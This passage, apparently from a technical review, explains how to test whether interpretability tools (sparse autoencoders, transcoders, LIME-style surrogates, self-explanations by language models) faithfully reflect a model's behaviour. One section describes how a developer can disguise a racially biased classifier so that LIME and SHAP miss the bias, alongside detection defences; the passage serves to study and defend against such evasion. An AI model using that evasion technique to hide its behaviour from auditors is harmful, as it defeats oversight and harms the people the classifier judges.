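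Antal and colleagues ran this test on the two layers of their disease-trajectory network, using 100,000 positions in patients' histories:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 15.1 | 20.9 |
| Variance unexplained | 0.088% | 0.288% |
| KL | 0.00696 | 0.02135 |
| Top predictions unchanged | 98.6% | 98.1% |

Unexplained variance and KL are both about three times as high in the second layer, as expected, since both grow with the square of the error. The share of changed predictions rises from 1.4% to 1.9%. If it grew in proportion to the square root of KL, which rises by 75%, it would reach about 2.5%. Two layers are too few to test this rule, but they show that a threefold difference in KL can correspond to a small difference in the share of changed predictions.

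The high agreement may partly reflect easy predictions. The researchers fitted and evaluated the autoencoders on complete histories, where the network's input includes the diagnosis at each position. A similar network they trained earlier named about 97% of visible diagnoses correctly. Such predictions probably have wide margins, so a small reconstruction error rarely changes them. When the researchers hide a diagnosis, the network is much less certain and its first choice is right only 18.3% of the time, so agreement could be considerably lower. Someone who plans to use the network for prediction would want the test repeated on hidden diagnoses.

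### Recovered loss

Many papers on sparse autoencoders report recovered loss instead of changed predictions. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss is better. If $H$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ its loss when it runs on reconstructions, and $H_0$ its loss when the researcher sets the activations to zero, then

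$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H}$$

An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.

Zeroing the activations can damage a language model so badly that nearly anything looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.2 on reconstructions and 12 on zeros. The autoencoder recovers 8.8 of the 9 points, or 98%. But a rise of 0.2 means the probability of the correct token fell by 18% on average (geometric mean). A much worse autoencoder that raised the loss to 4.0 would cut that probability by 63% and still recover 89%.

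A less destructive baseline gives the same autoencoder a lower score. If replacing every activation with its average value produced a loss of 5.0, the first autoencoder would recover 1.8 of 2 points, or 90%, and the worse one would recover only half. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a recovered loss.

The same increase in loss can look small on one measure and large on another. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, measured against the zero baseline. Yet with the autoencoder's reconstructions inserted, GPT-4's loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The researchers prefer to report this equivalent training compute.

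Recovered loss has a second problem that changing the baseline doesn't fix. As with accuracy, improvements on some inputs can cancel declines on others. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.6 on each of two messages. With the layer inserted, they become 0.9 and 0.4. The loss is exactly the same, because 0.6 × 0.6 equals 0.9 × 0.4, so recovered loss is 100%. But the classifier now gives the second message the wrong label. Dutta and colleagues make the same objection to perplexity, a common score that depends only on the loss.

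Researchers still use recovered loss with the zero baseline. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) uses it along with explained variance to show that its training method improves reconstruction. Recovered loss can help rank autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, where $H_0$ and $H$ are fixed, but it can't replace a count of changed predictions.

### When one direction dominates the score

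Explained variance can mislead even more than recovered loss. Language models often produce a few activations that are far larger than the rest, typically at particular tokens such as the first in a text. These massive activations attract the network's attention to those tokens. They can also account for almost all of the variance, because variance depends on squared distances, so a component can score well while reconstructing the other activations poorly.

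Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models. In middle layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{main}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

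If the main direction has 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but misses 30% of everything else leaves only 0.3% of the total unexplained, so its developer can report 99.7% of variance explained. The most extreme case Delisle and Tan measured was Qwen-2.5-7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. They call the variance outside the main direction "content variance", although it may not all affect the network's predictions.

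The explained variance in this invented case, 99.7%, is the same as for the disease-trajectory network. Nothing suggests that one direction dominates that network's activations, but explained variance alone can't rule it out. Counting changed predictions gives better evidence because the count doesn't depend on how the variance is distributed.

The problem also affects vision models. In DINOv2, an image-processing network, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34.3% of the content variance. In autoencoders released by other groups, the gap depended heavily on how researchers prepared the activations. For the Qwen Scope collection, the unexplained percentage of content variance was typically about 99 times that of total variance. After Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme sizes, the two percentages were nearly equal.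 A developer can therefore get very different scores for the same autoencoder by keeping or dropping a small share of the activations.

Massive activations also make the features harder to trust. An autoencoder can build the main direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one increased the loss. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in an autoencoder trained from another random seed. Leaving out the few features that partly align with the main direction solved most of this problem without retraining.

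They also tested a more thorough repair, which they call a bypass. They removed the main direction from the activations, trained the autoencoder on what was left, and added the original component back to its output before the network continued. Compared with ordinary autoencoders, this reduced the increase in the language model's loss by up to 44% and the content error by up to 34%. However, it made the explanation less complete, because the autoencoder's features no longer describe the largest part of the activations.

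### Choosing between autoencoders

Other benchmarks try to measure the quality of an autoencoder's features, which reconstruction scores don't capture. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of such tests, treats good reconstruction with few active features as necessary but not sufficient for good quality. One of its tests measures how well a few features can identify, for example, the language of a text. Another checks whether removing certain features can eliminate a bias deliberately introduced into a classifier.

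In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of these tests and found serious faults in spurious correlation removal (the bias test) and targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing features damages the detection of one concept more than others. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features, and 11 of them scored higher on the bias test than an autoencoder that recovered its features perfectly. At some settings, scores on both tests fell during an autoencoder's training, which would mean that training made it worse.

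Random variation was another problem. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different seeds. On one version of targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094, and the scores of two autoencoders would have to differ by at least 0.083 to tell them apart reliably from a single run of each. On the best test of concept detection, which uses 113 datasets, the average was 0.800 and a difference of 0.008 was enough.

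When Chanin compared four similar designs, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between them that could be distinguished from random variation with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different design scored best with each of three training seeds.

Reconstruction scores are therefore the most dependable way to rank similar autoencoders, but a repeatable score can still fail to measure what matters, as in Delisle and Tan's results. A developer who wants to keep a classifier's predictions unchanged could use reconstruction error to choose a few candidates, then insert each one into the network and count the labels that change.

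### Replacing many parts at once

An autoencoder in one layer describes the activations there but not the calculations that lead from one layer to the next. To trace those calculations, researchers replace many parts of the network at once, so errors are more likely to accumulate.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this by replacing the network's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. They call the resulting network a replacement model. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of its own block and all later ones.

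In one study, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model replaced 17 blocks. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, earlier replacements change the inputs to later ones. A small loss at each replacement could produce this result. If each replacement preserved 96% of predictions, independently of the others, and no later replacement restored an earlier prediction, 17 of them would preserve 0.96<sup>17</sup>, or about 50%.

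The 50% isn't directly comparable with the 98% for the disease-trajectory network. The number of replacements differed, and Ameisen and colleagues also kept only prompts on which the original model was right but gave the correct token a probability below 80%. This excluded the easy tokens, on which agreement is usually highest. Because the original model was right on every prompt, every disagreement was a change from right to wrong. A random sample of text would probably have shown higher agreement and some changes from wrong to right.

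### Adding the error back

Researchers can avoid all these changes by adding the reconstruction error back. If the activations are $x$ and the reconstruction is $\hat{x}$, the error is $x - \hat{x}$, and the next layer receives

$$\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x$$

The predictions are then the same as before, apart from rounding. In effect the autoencoder has become the pass-through layer from the earlier controls.

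Perfect agreement of this kind says nothing about the quality of the explanation. An autoencoder that outputs only zeros would also give it, because the error would then contain the whole of the activations. The message about the double charge shows what can go wrong in a less extreme case. If the scores are weighted sums of the activations, each one divides into a part from the features and a part from the error:

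| | From features | From error | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Delivery | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The classifier sends the message to billing, as the original does, but only because of the error, which has no interpretation. The features alone favour delivery, so a clerk who reads the list of active features would see reasons for a decision that the classifier didn't make.

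The company can look for such cases by running the autoencoder with and without the error. If 3% of labels change without the error, the features alone lead to a different department for 3% of messages. The company could keep the error in the live system, so that every customer gets the original label, and withhold the explanation for those messages.

Ameisen and colleagues use the same idea in a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They add the transcoder's error at every block and keep the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors from that prompt. All the activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, a write-up by the interpretability company Goodfire, contrasts this with the full replacement model, which runs on the reconstructions alone.

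To measure how much remains unexplained, Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the prompt's tokens and the active features influence the output. Each error is a node that affects other nodes but has no inputs, so the graph doesn't show what caused it. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that they can trace to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come from errors. For one example prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. About 39% of the influence on the output therefore came from errors, even though the local replacement model reproduced that output perfectly.

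Errors can make up most of the explanation on unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Average scores would hide this problem, though an auditor may care most about inputs like this one.

The original model and its local replacement may also produce matching outputs on a prompt but respond differently when their activations are altered. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by altering activations in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a possible reason, based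 on a small artificial network whose calculations the researchers knew in advance. The network worked in several steps, but a cross-layer transcoder could represent them as a sum of single steps and still match the network's behaviour. Common penalties for using many features can encourage this shortcut.

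## Testing a separate model that imitates the classifier

A surrogate leaves the classifier's predictions as they are, so the company has no changed labels to count and measures the surrogate's fidelity instead.

### One tree for the whole classifier

A global surrogate imitates the classifier on all its inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an early method that builds a single decision tree from a network's predictions.

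An ordinary decision tree learns from a fixed set of examples, so each branch has fewer to learn from as the tree grows. If 400 examples start at the top and every split halves them, each branch has only 25 after four splits. At each branch, TREPAN can generate new examples that meet all the conditions on the path to it and have the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples, real and generated, before choosing a split.

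To decide which branch $n$ to extend next, TREPAN computes

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A branch that 30% of inputs reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.03. A branch that 2% reach, with 40% fidelity, scores only 0.012 and has to wait. This is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, but it could contribute to the gaps between groups of people described earlier.

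Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 splits per tree and measured fidelity on held-out examples:

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
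| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The promoter tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network's predictions. Two classifiers with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on 80.5% of examples, and the tree achieves only 27% of the possible improvement from there to full agreement. For congressional voting, the figure is 74%. The promoter tree is a decent classifier, but it may not reliably show how the network decides.

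An overall figure can also hide poor fidelity on the classifier's mistakes, which are often what people want explained. *NN2Rules* (2022), which describes a way to extract a list of rules from a network, therefore reports fidelity on the mistakes separately. Suppose a tree matches the company's classifier on 940 of 1,000 messages, and 40 of the 60 mismatches are among the 100 messages the classifier gets wrong. Fidelity is then 97.8% where the classifier is right but only 60% where it is wrong.

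### A model fitted around one input

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known way to build a local surrogate. To explain why the complaint about a double charge went to billing, LIME makes many copies of the message with random words missing and records the classifier's billing probability for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the words to those probabilities. If "charged" gets a weight of 0.4, removing that word should lower the billing probability by about 0.4.

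Copies that are closer to the original message count for more in the fit. If $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for copy $z$ and $g(z)$ the surrogate's, LIME looks for a surrogate with few words and a low value of

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-\text{dist}(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $\text{dist}(x,z)$ is the distance between the copy and the original message $x$, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

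An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why people find LIME useful. They trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the posts' headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have failed on posts from other sources.

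A local surrogate can still fit badly. The classifier may behave in a way that no weighted sum can match, even close to the input, or the surrogate's features may not capture what the classifier uses. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that an explanation made of image patches can't show why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". They suggest showing users an estimate of how faithful each explanation is, but they propose computing it on the same generated samples that LIME used to fit the surrogate, so the estimate is likely to be too favourable.

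### Setting up the test

The company should first decide which inputs the surrogate is supposed to describe, since this determines the evaluation distribution. An auditor who wants to know how the classifier treats similar customers needs real messages that resemble the one being explained. A clerk who wants to know what would have happened if the customer had left out a word needs altered copies of the message. Burger distinguishes the evaluation distribution from the fitting distribution, which supplies the samples for building the surrogate. The two can differ, but if the company lets the software choose both, it may test the surrogate on inputs that are irrelevant to the auditor's or clerk's question.

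The company must test the surrogate on inputs that were not used to fit it, even if both sets come from the same distribution. It runs the surrogate and the classifier on these test inputs and scores the surrogate against the classifier's outputs, not the correct labels. It should also run the same test on a trivial predictor, such as one that always answers "billing", to see how much of the surrogate's fidelity comes from one label being common.

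### Squared disagreement and skill

Burger's average squared gap suits a surrogate that outputs probabilities. If $\mu$ is the evaluation distribution, the formula is

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[(g(x) - f(x))^2\right]$$

Squared disagreement can be interpreted using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose an event occurs with the classifier's probability $f$. Forecasting the surrogate's probability $g$ gives an expected Brier score of $f(1-g)^2 + (1-f)g^2$, while forecasting $f$ gives $f(1-f)$. The difference is $(g-f)^2$, so squared disagreement is how much worse the expected Brier score gets when the surrogate's forecast is used and the classifier's is correct.

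The skill score compares the surrogate's disagreement with that of a reference predictor $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The reference can be as simple as a constant. Suppose the classifier's billing probability averaged 0.55 on the fitting inputs, and the company tests the surrogate on four new copies of the message:

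| Copy | Classifier | Surrogate | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Average squared gap | | 0.015 | 0.0875 |

The skill is 1 − 0.015/0.0875, or 0.83.

Many papers instead report R², which is the same formula with the classifier's average output on the evaluation inputs as the constant. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use it to measure local fidelity in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, and note that a negative value means a surrogate is worse than a constant.

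R² measures disagreement relative to the variance of the classifier's probabilities, so the same R² can correspond to large or small gaps. An R² of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variance unexplained. If the classifier's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4, the typical gap is 0.11, which could change many labels, but if their standard deviation is 0.05, the typical gap is only 0.014.

R² can also make a harmless error look serious. Suppose the classifier gives four copies billing probabilities of 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and the surrogate is 0.05 too low on each. The two models assign the same labels, but R² is −4 because the classifier's outputs vary so little that a constant prediction of 0.95 would be closer to them than the surrogate is. The company should therefore report squared disagreement and the agreement rate alongside skill or R².

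### Poor fidelity close to the explained input

A local surrogate can match the classifier well on average but poorly near the input it is supposed to explain. Burger showed this with points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each label. The classifier was a small neural network trained on 2,000 points. Burger picked 50 locations where the network was nearly undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. He then fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 random points around each location and tested it on another 4,500 from the same distribution.

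| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The reference was the average of the network's probabilities on the fitting points. Burger calculated skill for each of the 50 locations and then averaged the results.

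Squared disagreement near the explained input was twice the overall figure. Taking the square root, the surrogate's probability typically differed from the classifier's by about 0.33 in the region where a user would most want to rely on it. This error has little effect on the overall figure because so few test points lie there. Eliminating the error within a distance of 0.3 would only have lowered the overall figure from 0.054 to 0.049.

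A logistic surrogate draws a straight boundary, while the network's boundary curves. This mismatch is a more likely cause of the surrogate's poor performance than Burger's decision to fit it to the network's labels, which carry less information than its probabilities do. A second surrogate, fitted to the probabilities, had almost exactly the same disagreement near the input. Burger also chose only undecided locations, so a surrogate might do better around an input that the network classifies with confidence.

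Nearby test points become much scarcer as the number of features grows. If Burger's sampling method were applied to five features instead of two, only about one test point in 8,000 would lie within 0.3 of the explained input.

LIME's width setting matters for the same reason. The default is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu consider too wide to be truly local in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025). They tested several widths, scoring each surrogate on 50,000 samples generated from a neighbourhood of the same width. On a wine dataset with 13 features and a naive Bayes classifier, LIME's root mean squared error was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at the default of about 2.7. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so LIME's surrogates at the default width did worse on average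 than that constant.

Shrestha and colleagues propose sampling directly from the chosen neighbourhood and fitting a nonlinear surrogate. At the default width, this reduced the error on the wine data to 0.245, which is much better but still high for a probability.

### Samples that don't resemble real inputs

Generated samples may also be impossible. In a second experiment, Burger took five numerical features from a US census dataset (age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours) and generated 5,000 variations of each of 250 people's records by adding Gaussian noise. About 73% of the variations had impossible values, usually negative capital gains or losses, which the dataset doesn't allow.

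The rate is so high because most people have neither capital gains nor losses. Noise added to a zero makes it negative half the time, so at least one of two zeros becomes negative three quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between features still left 73% of the variations impossible. Drawing from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible values.

The 73% applies to those five features and that kind of noise, not to LIME in general. When Burger ran LIME's own sampler on six features without capital gains or losses, only 0.2% of the samples were physically impossible. But a detector trained on real records still flagged 36% of LIME's samples as unusual combinations, compared with 10% of real records it hadn't seen.

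Preserving the correlations between features when adding noise produces fewer odd combinations of values. In breast cancer data, a tumour's average radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Adding noise to each independently made 66% of samples unusual, compared with 12% when the correlation was preserved. Preserving the correlation made almost no difference for radius and texture, which are only weakly related.

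Unrealistic samples don't necessarily make a surrogate inaccurate, and someone testing how a classifier handles strange inputs may want them. But anyone who uses them should do so deliberately and tell readers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the distribution of generated samples as one of five choices that determine what such an explanation means, and propose a checklist for reporting them.

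### Different explanations with the same fidelity

In the third experiment, Burger changed only the samples and measured the effect on the explanation. The classifier was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) trained on six census features. For each of 250 people, Burger made several sets of 1,500 samples, each in a different way, fitted a linear surrogate to each set with LIME's procedure, and tested all the surrogates on the 50 most similar held-out records. Burger started with a sample of whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data.

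| Fitting samples | Most important feature changed | Squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole records | | 0.0064 |
| Whole records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical features shuffled between records | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the most important feature for 16% to 20% of people, but fidelity barely changed. At the explained record, the shuffled versions were slightly more accurate. This may be the same problem as with the word "charged" and the currency sign. In census data, almost everyone listed as a husband is also listed as married, so a surrogate can put its weight on either feature.

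The second row shows how much results vary from sampling alone. Drawing another sample of the same kind changed the most important feature for 8% of people, so part of the shuffling effect is probably due to chance.

LIME's own sampler changed far more explanations and had much lower fidelity on real records. It differs from the other methods in several ways, including how widely it spreads the samples, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused these results.

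### Hiding a biased classifier from the explanation

Unrealistic samples also give a dishonest developer a way to cheat. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a classifier with three parts. The first based its predictions only on race, or on gender in one dataset. The second used only a harmless feature, such as a random number. The third was a detector trained to distinguish real records from samples like those LIME generates. If the detector classified an input as real, the classifier used the biased part's prediction. Otherwise, it used the harmless part's.

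"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested a biased classifier disguised to look harmless to LIME, using records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. On held-out real records, the disguised classifier always gave the same label as the original biased one. LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every defendant and community, and for 91% of the loan applicants. In one defendant's explanation, the disguise changed the weight on race from −0.42 to 0 and the weight on the harmless feature, a random number, from 0 to 0.42.

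SHAP, another popular method, divides a prediction among the features and makes its samples by replacing some of a record's values with typical ones. The trick worked less well against SHAP. The harmless feature ranked first in 84% to 100% of cases, but the disguised classifier agreed with the biased one on only 75% to 91% of real records, because SHAP's samples are harder to tell from real inputs. When Slack and colleagues split the harmless decision between two random features, the protected feature dropped from first place in only about 70% of cases.

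Checking the surrogate's fidelity on LIME's own samples wouldn't expose the deception, because the classifier does follow the harmless feature on those samples, and a surrogate that relies on that feature matches it closely. Real records should expose it, because the classifier bases its decisions about them on race. If the harmless feature is a coin flip, a surrogate that follows it will match those decisions only about half the time. This is a strong reason to include real inputs in the evaluation distribution, whatever the fitting samples look like.

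Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tried to repair the explanation methods themselves. They replaced the random noise with samples from generators, which are programs that learn what real records look like. They gave the attacker the same generators, which makes the test fairly demanding. The best generator made LIME much harder to fool on the data on defendants and loan applicants, but not on the data on communities, where many features are percentages that must add up to 100. The generators probably missed these strict relationships, while the attacker's detector could pick them up. The defence also needs realistic training data, and they want the law to give inspectors access to such data.

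In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) looked for the deception directly by comparing the classifier's label for each generated sample with its labels for the most similar real records. If these labels differ far more for generated samples than for real records, the classifier may be treating the generated samples differently. With a suitable threshold, this caught every attack in their tests without a false alarm. A wide range of thresholds worked for SHAP, but for LIME the highest score without an attack was 0.11 and the lowest with one was 0.12, so an auditor choosing the threshold in advance could easily get it wrong. They also discarded suspicious samples and drew new ones, which brought the hidden features back into the explanations.

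In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method, multiplying each feature's LIME and SHAP values. When they reproduced the original attack on the defendants' records, the combination resisted better detectors than SHAP alone did and failed more gradually than LIME. But they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that an attacker could build one for the combination.

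### Matching the network but losing its advantage

A surrogate built in good faith, with high fidelity on the right inputs, may still miss what made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh fits a linear surrogate to a network that predicts numbers and calls the R² between their outputs the linearity score. A network that had learned a wavy curve almost perfectly scored about 0, because no straight line can follow that curve.

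On medical insurance costs, the surrogate explained 92% of the variance in the network's outputs, a linearity score of 0.92. But R² against the actual costs was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data, and only 0.67 for the surrogate. The 8% of variance that the surrogate missed could therefore contain most of the network's 9-percentage-point advantage over the direct linear model.

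The surrogate probably did worse than the direct linear model because it copied some of the network's errors but lost the curved relationships that made up for them. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, the best linear imitation of it would be the same as the best linear model of the data.

Classifiers can have the same problem. In Craven and Shavlik's voting data, the network was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary tree. TREPAN's tree kept about half of that advantage, although it disagreed with the network on 4.1% of examples, enough to have erased all of it. On the heart disease data, TREPAN's tree kept most of the advantage, so high fidelity sometimes does preserve what the network learned. To check whether a surrogate has done so, a developer has to train a simple model of the same kind directly on the correct labels and compare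 its accuracy with that of the surrogate and the network.

A comparison of the surrogate's errors with the network's may not hold for new inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. In those areas the surrogate's typical error was 38% larger than the network's, but in the richest 10% it was 9% smaller. Detecting this reversal required the actual prices, because the linearity score, which measures how closely the surrogate imitates the network, was about 0.65 in both groups.

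## Testing whether asking a language model to explain changes its answer

A company whose classifier is a language model can ask the model to explain its own answer instead of building a surrogate. Unlike a surrogate, the request becomes part of the classifier's input, so it can change the label.

### How the request reaches the label

A language model computes the probability of each token from the prompt and from everything it has already written. Suppose a customer complains about a double charge and also mentions that the parcel came late. If the company asks for an explanation first, the model might start by discussing the charge or the parcel. Say it does each half the time, and then chooses billing with probability 0.9 after discussing the charge and 0.3 after discussing the parcel. Its overall probability of choosing billing is 0.6, but after the first sentence the choice is much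 less open. In general, if $x$ is the message with its instructions, $r$ the request and $e$ an explanation the model could write, the probability of label $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x, r) = \sum_e P(e \mid x, r)\,P(y \mid x, r, e)$$

If the model writes the label first, no explanation exists yet and the sum disappears. But $r$ is still in the prompt, so $P(y \mid x, r)$ can differ from $P(y \mid x)$, the probability without the request. A test therefore needs three conditions:

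| Condition | What comes before the label |
|---|---|
| Label only | Message and instructions |
| Label, then explanation | Message, instructions and request |
| Explanation, then label | Message, instructions, request and explanation |

Comparing label only with label first shows the effect of asking for an explanation. Comparing label first with explanation first shows the effect of writing the explanation before the label, although the two prompts also ask for the parts in a different order. The company can remove that difference by running the explanation-first prompt again with software that starts the model's answer with "Department:", which forces the model to choose a label immediately.

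Reasoning models complicate this design because they write out a chain of reasoning before the label in all three conditions, even when nobody asks for an explanation. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, requests for explanations changed the choices of conversational models more than those of most reasoning models. However, two reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think, made noticeably different choices when they had to give a mathematical explanation. The study didn't separate deciding first from explaining first, so its results can't show whether the request or the written explanation caused the shifts.

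### Keeping the prompts comparable

The prompts should be identical except for the request for an explanation. The options should stay in the same order, because the conversational models in the same study often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the two gambles. The answer format should stay the same too. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* that ChatGPT's accuracy at detecting toxic comments was 74.0% when it gave a label and 68.6% when it gave numerical scores. If a company asks for an explanation and switches to scores at the same time, it can't tell which change affected the labels.

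Any worked examples in the prompt should also be the same in every condition. The length limit on answers should be generous, because a model that explains first may reach it before giving a label.

Decoding, the way the software picks each token from the model's probabilities, needs the most care. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it samples, so the same prompt can produce different labels. If the probabilities are 0.57 for billing, 0.35 for delivery and 0.08 for returns, two runs of the same label-only prompt produce different labels about 55% of the time. A company that ran each prompt only once would mistake changes caused by sampling for an effect of asking for an explanation.

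Repeating only the label-only prompt isn't quite enough. Suppose the model chooses billing with probability 0.8 without the request and 0.6 with it, and otherwise chooses delivery. Two label-only runs disagree 32% of the time, two runs with the request disagree 48% of the time, and one of each disagrees 44% of the time. The request makes the answers more random as well as shifting them. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $d(p,q)$ is the chance that a draw from each gives different labels, then

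$$d(p,q) - \frac{d(p,p) + d(q,q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

Here this is 44% minus 40%, or 4 percentage points. It is zero only if the request leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The company should therefore run both prompts several times on each message and compare how often each label appears. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* ran every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and found that 50 runs led to much the same conclusions. At a temperature of 0, a few reruns are enough to measure the noise floor.

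### A rationale line that changed cell types

Fang, Fesser and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?*, tested the effect of asking for an explanation almost in isolation. They used C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter language model that identifies a cell's type from a list of its genes ordered by activity. They took 400 human cells from each of five collections, called atlases, and gave the model two prompts for each cell. The prompts had the same task sentence, gene list, answer format and order of options, but one also had a line after the cell type for a rationale, "the genes that support the call". The model wrote the cell type first, so the rationale itself couldn't affect it.

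| Atlas | Label text changed | Cell type changed | Right-to-wrong | Wrong-to-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune 1 | 21.5% | 9.8% | 49 | 7 |
| Immune 2 | 62.5% | 44.0% | 27 | 8 |
| Immune 3 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 37 | 3 |
| Pancreas | 18.0% | 9.8% | 22 | 2 |
| Lung | 34.5% | 18.0% | 5 | 37 |
| All 2,000 cells | 30.5% | 18.2% | 140 | 57 |

Accuracy fell from 45% to 41%, a net loss of 83 right answers.

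Random variation is unlikely to explain this result. Two runs of the same prompt are interchangeable, so on average as many answers should go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A split as uneven as 140 to 57 among 197 changes would very rarely occur by chance. Random variation could still account for some of the changes that cancelled out. For BioReason, another model in the study, the researchers reran identical prompts and none of the 1,449 labels changed. The same check on C2S-Scale would show whether its answers also stay the same between identical runs.

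### When two written labels count as the same

Asking for an explanation changed 30.5% of the labels if any difference in the text counts, but 18.2% if only a different cell type counts. About two fifths of the changed labels were therefore different names for the same cell type. Someone could make the effect look larger or smaller by choosing between these definitions.

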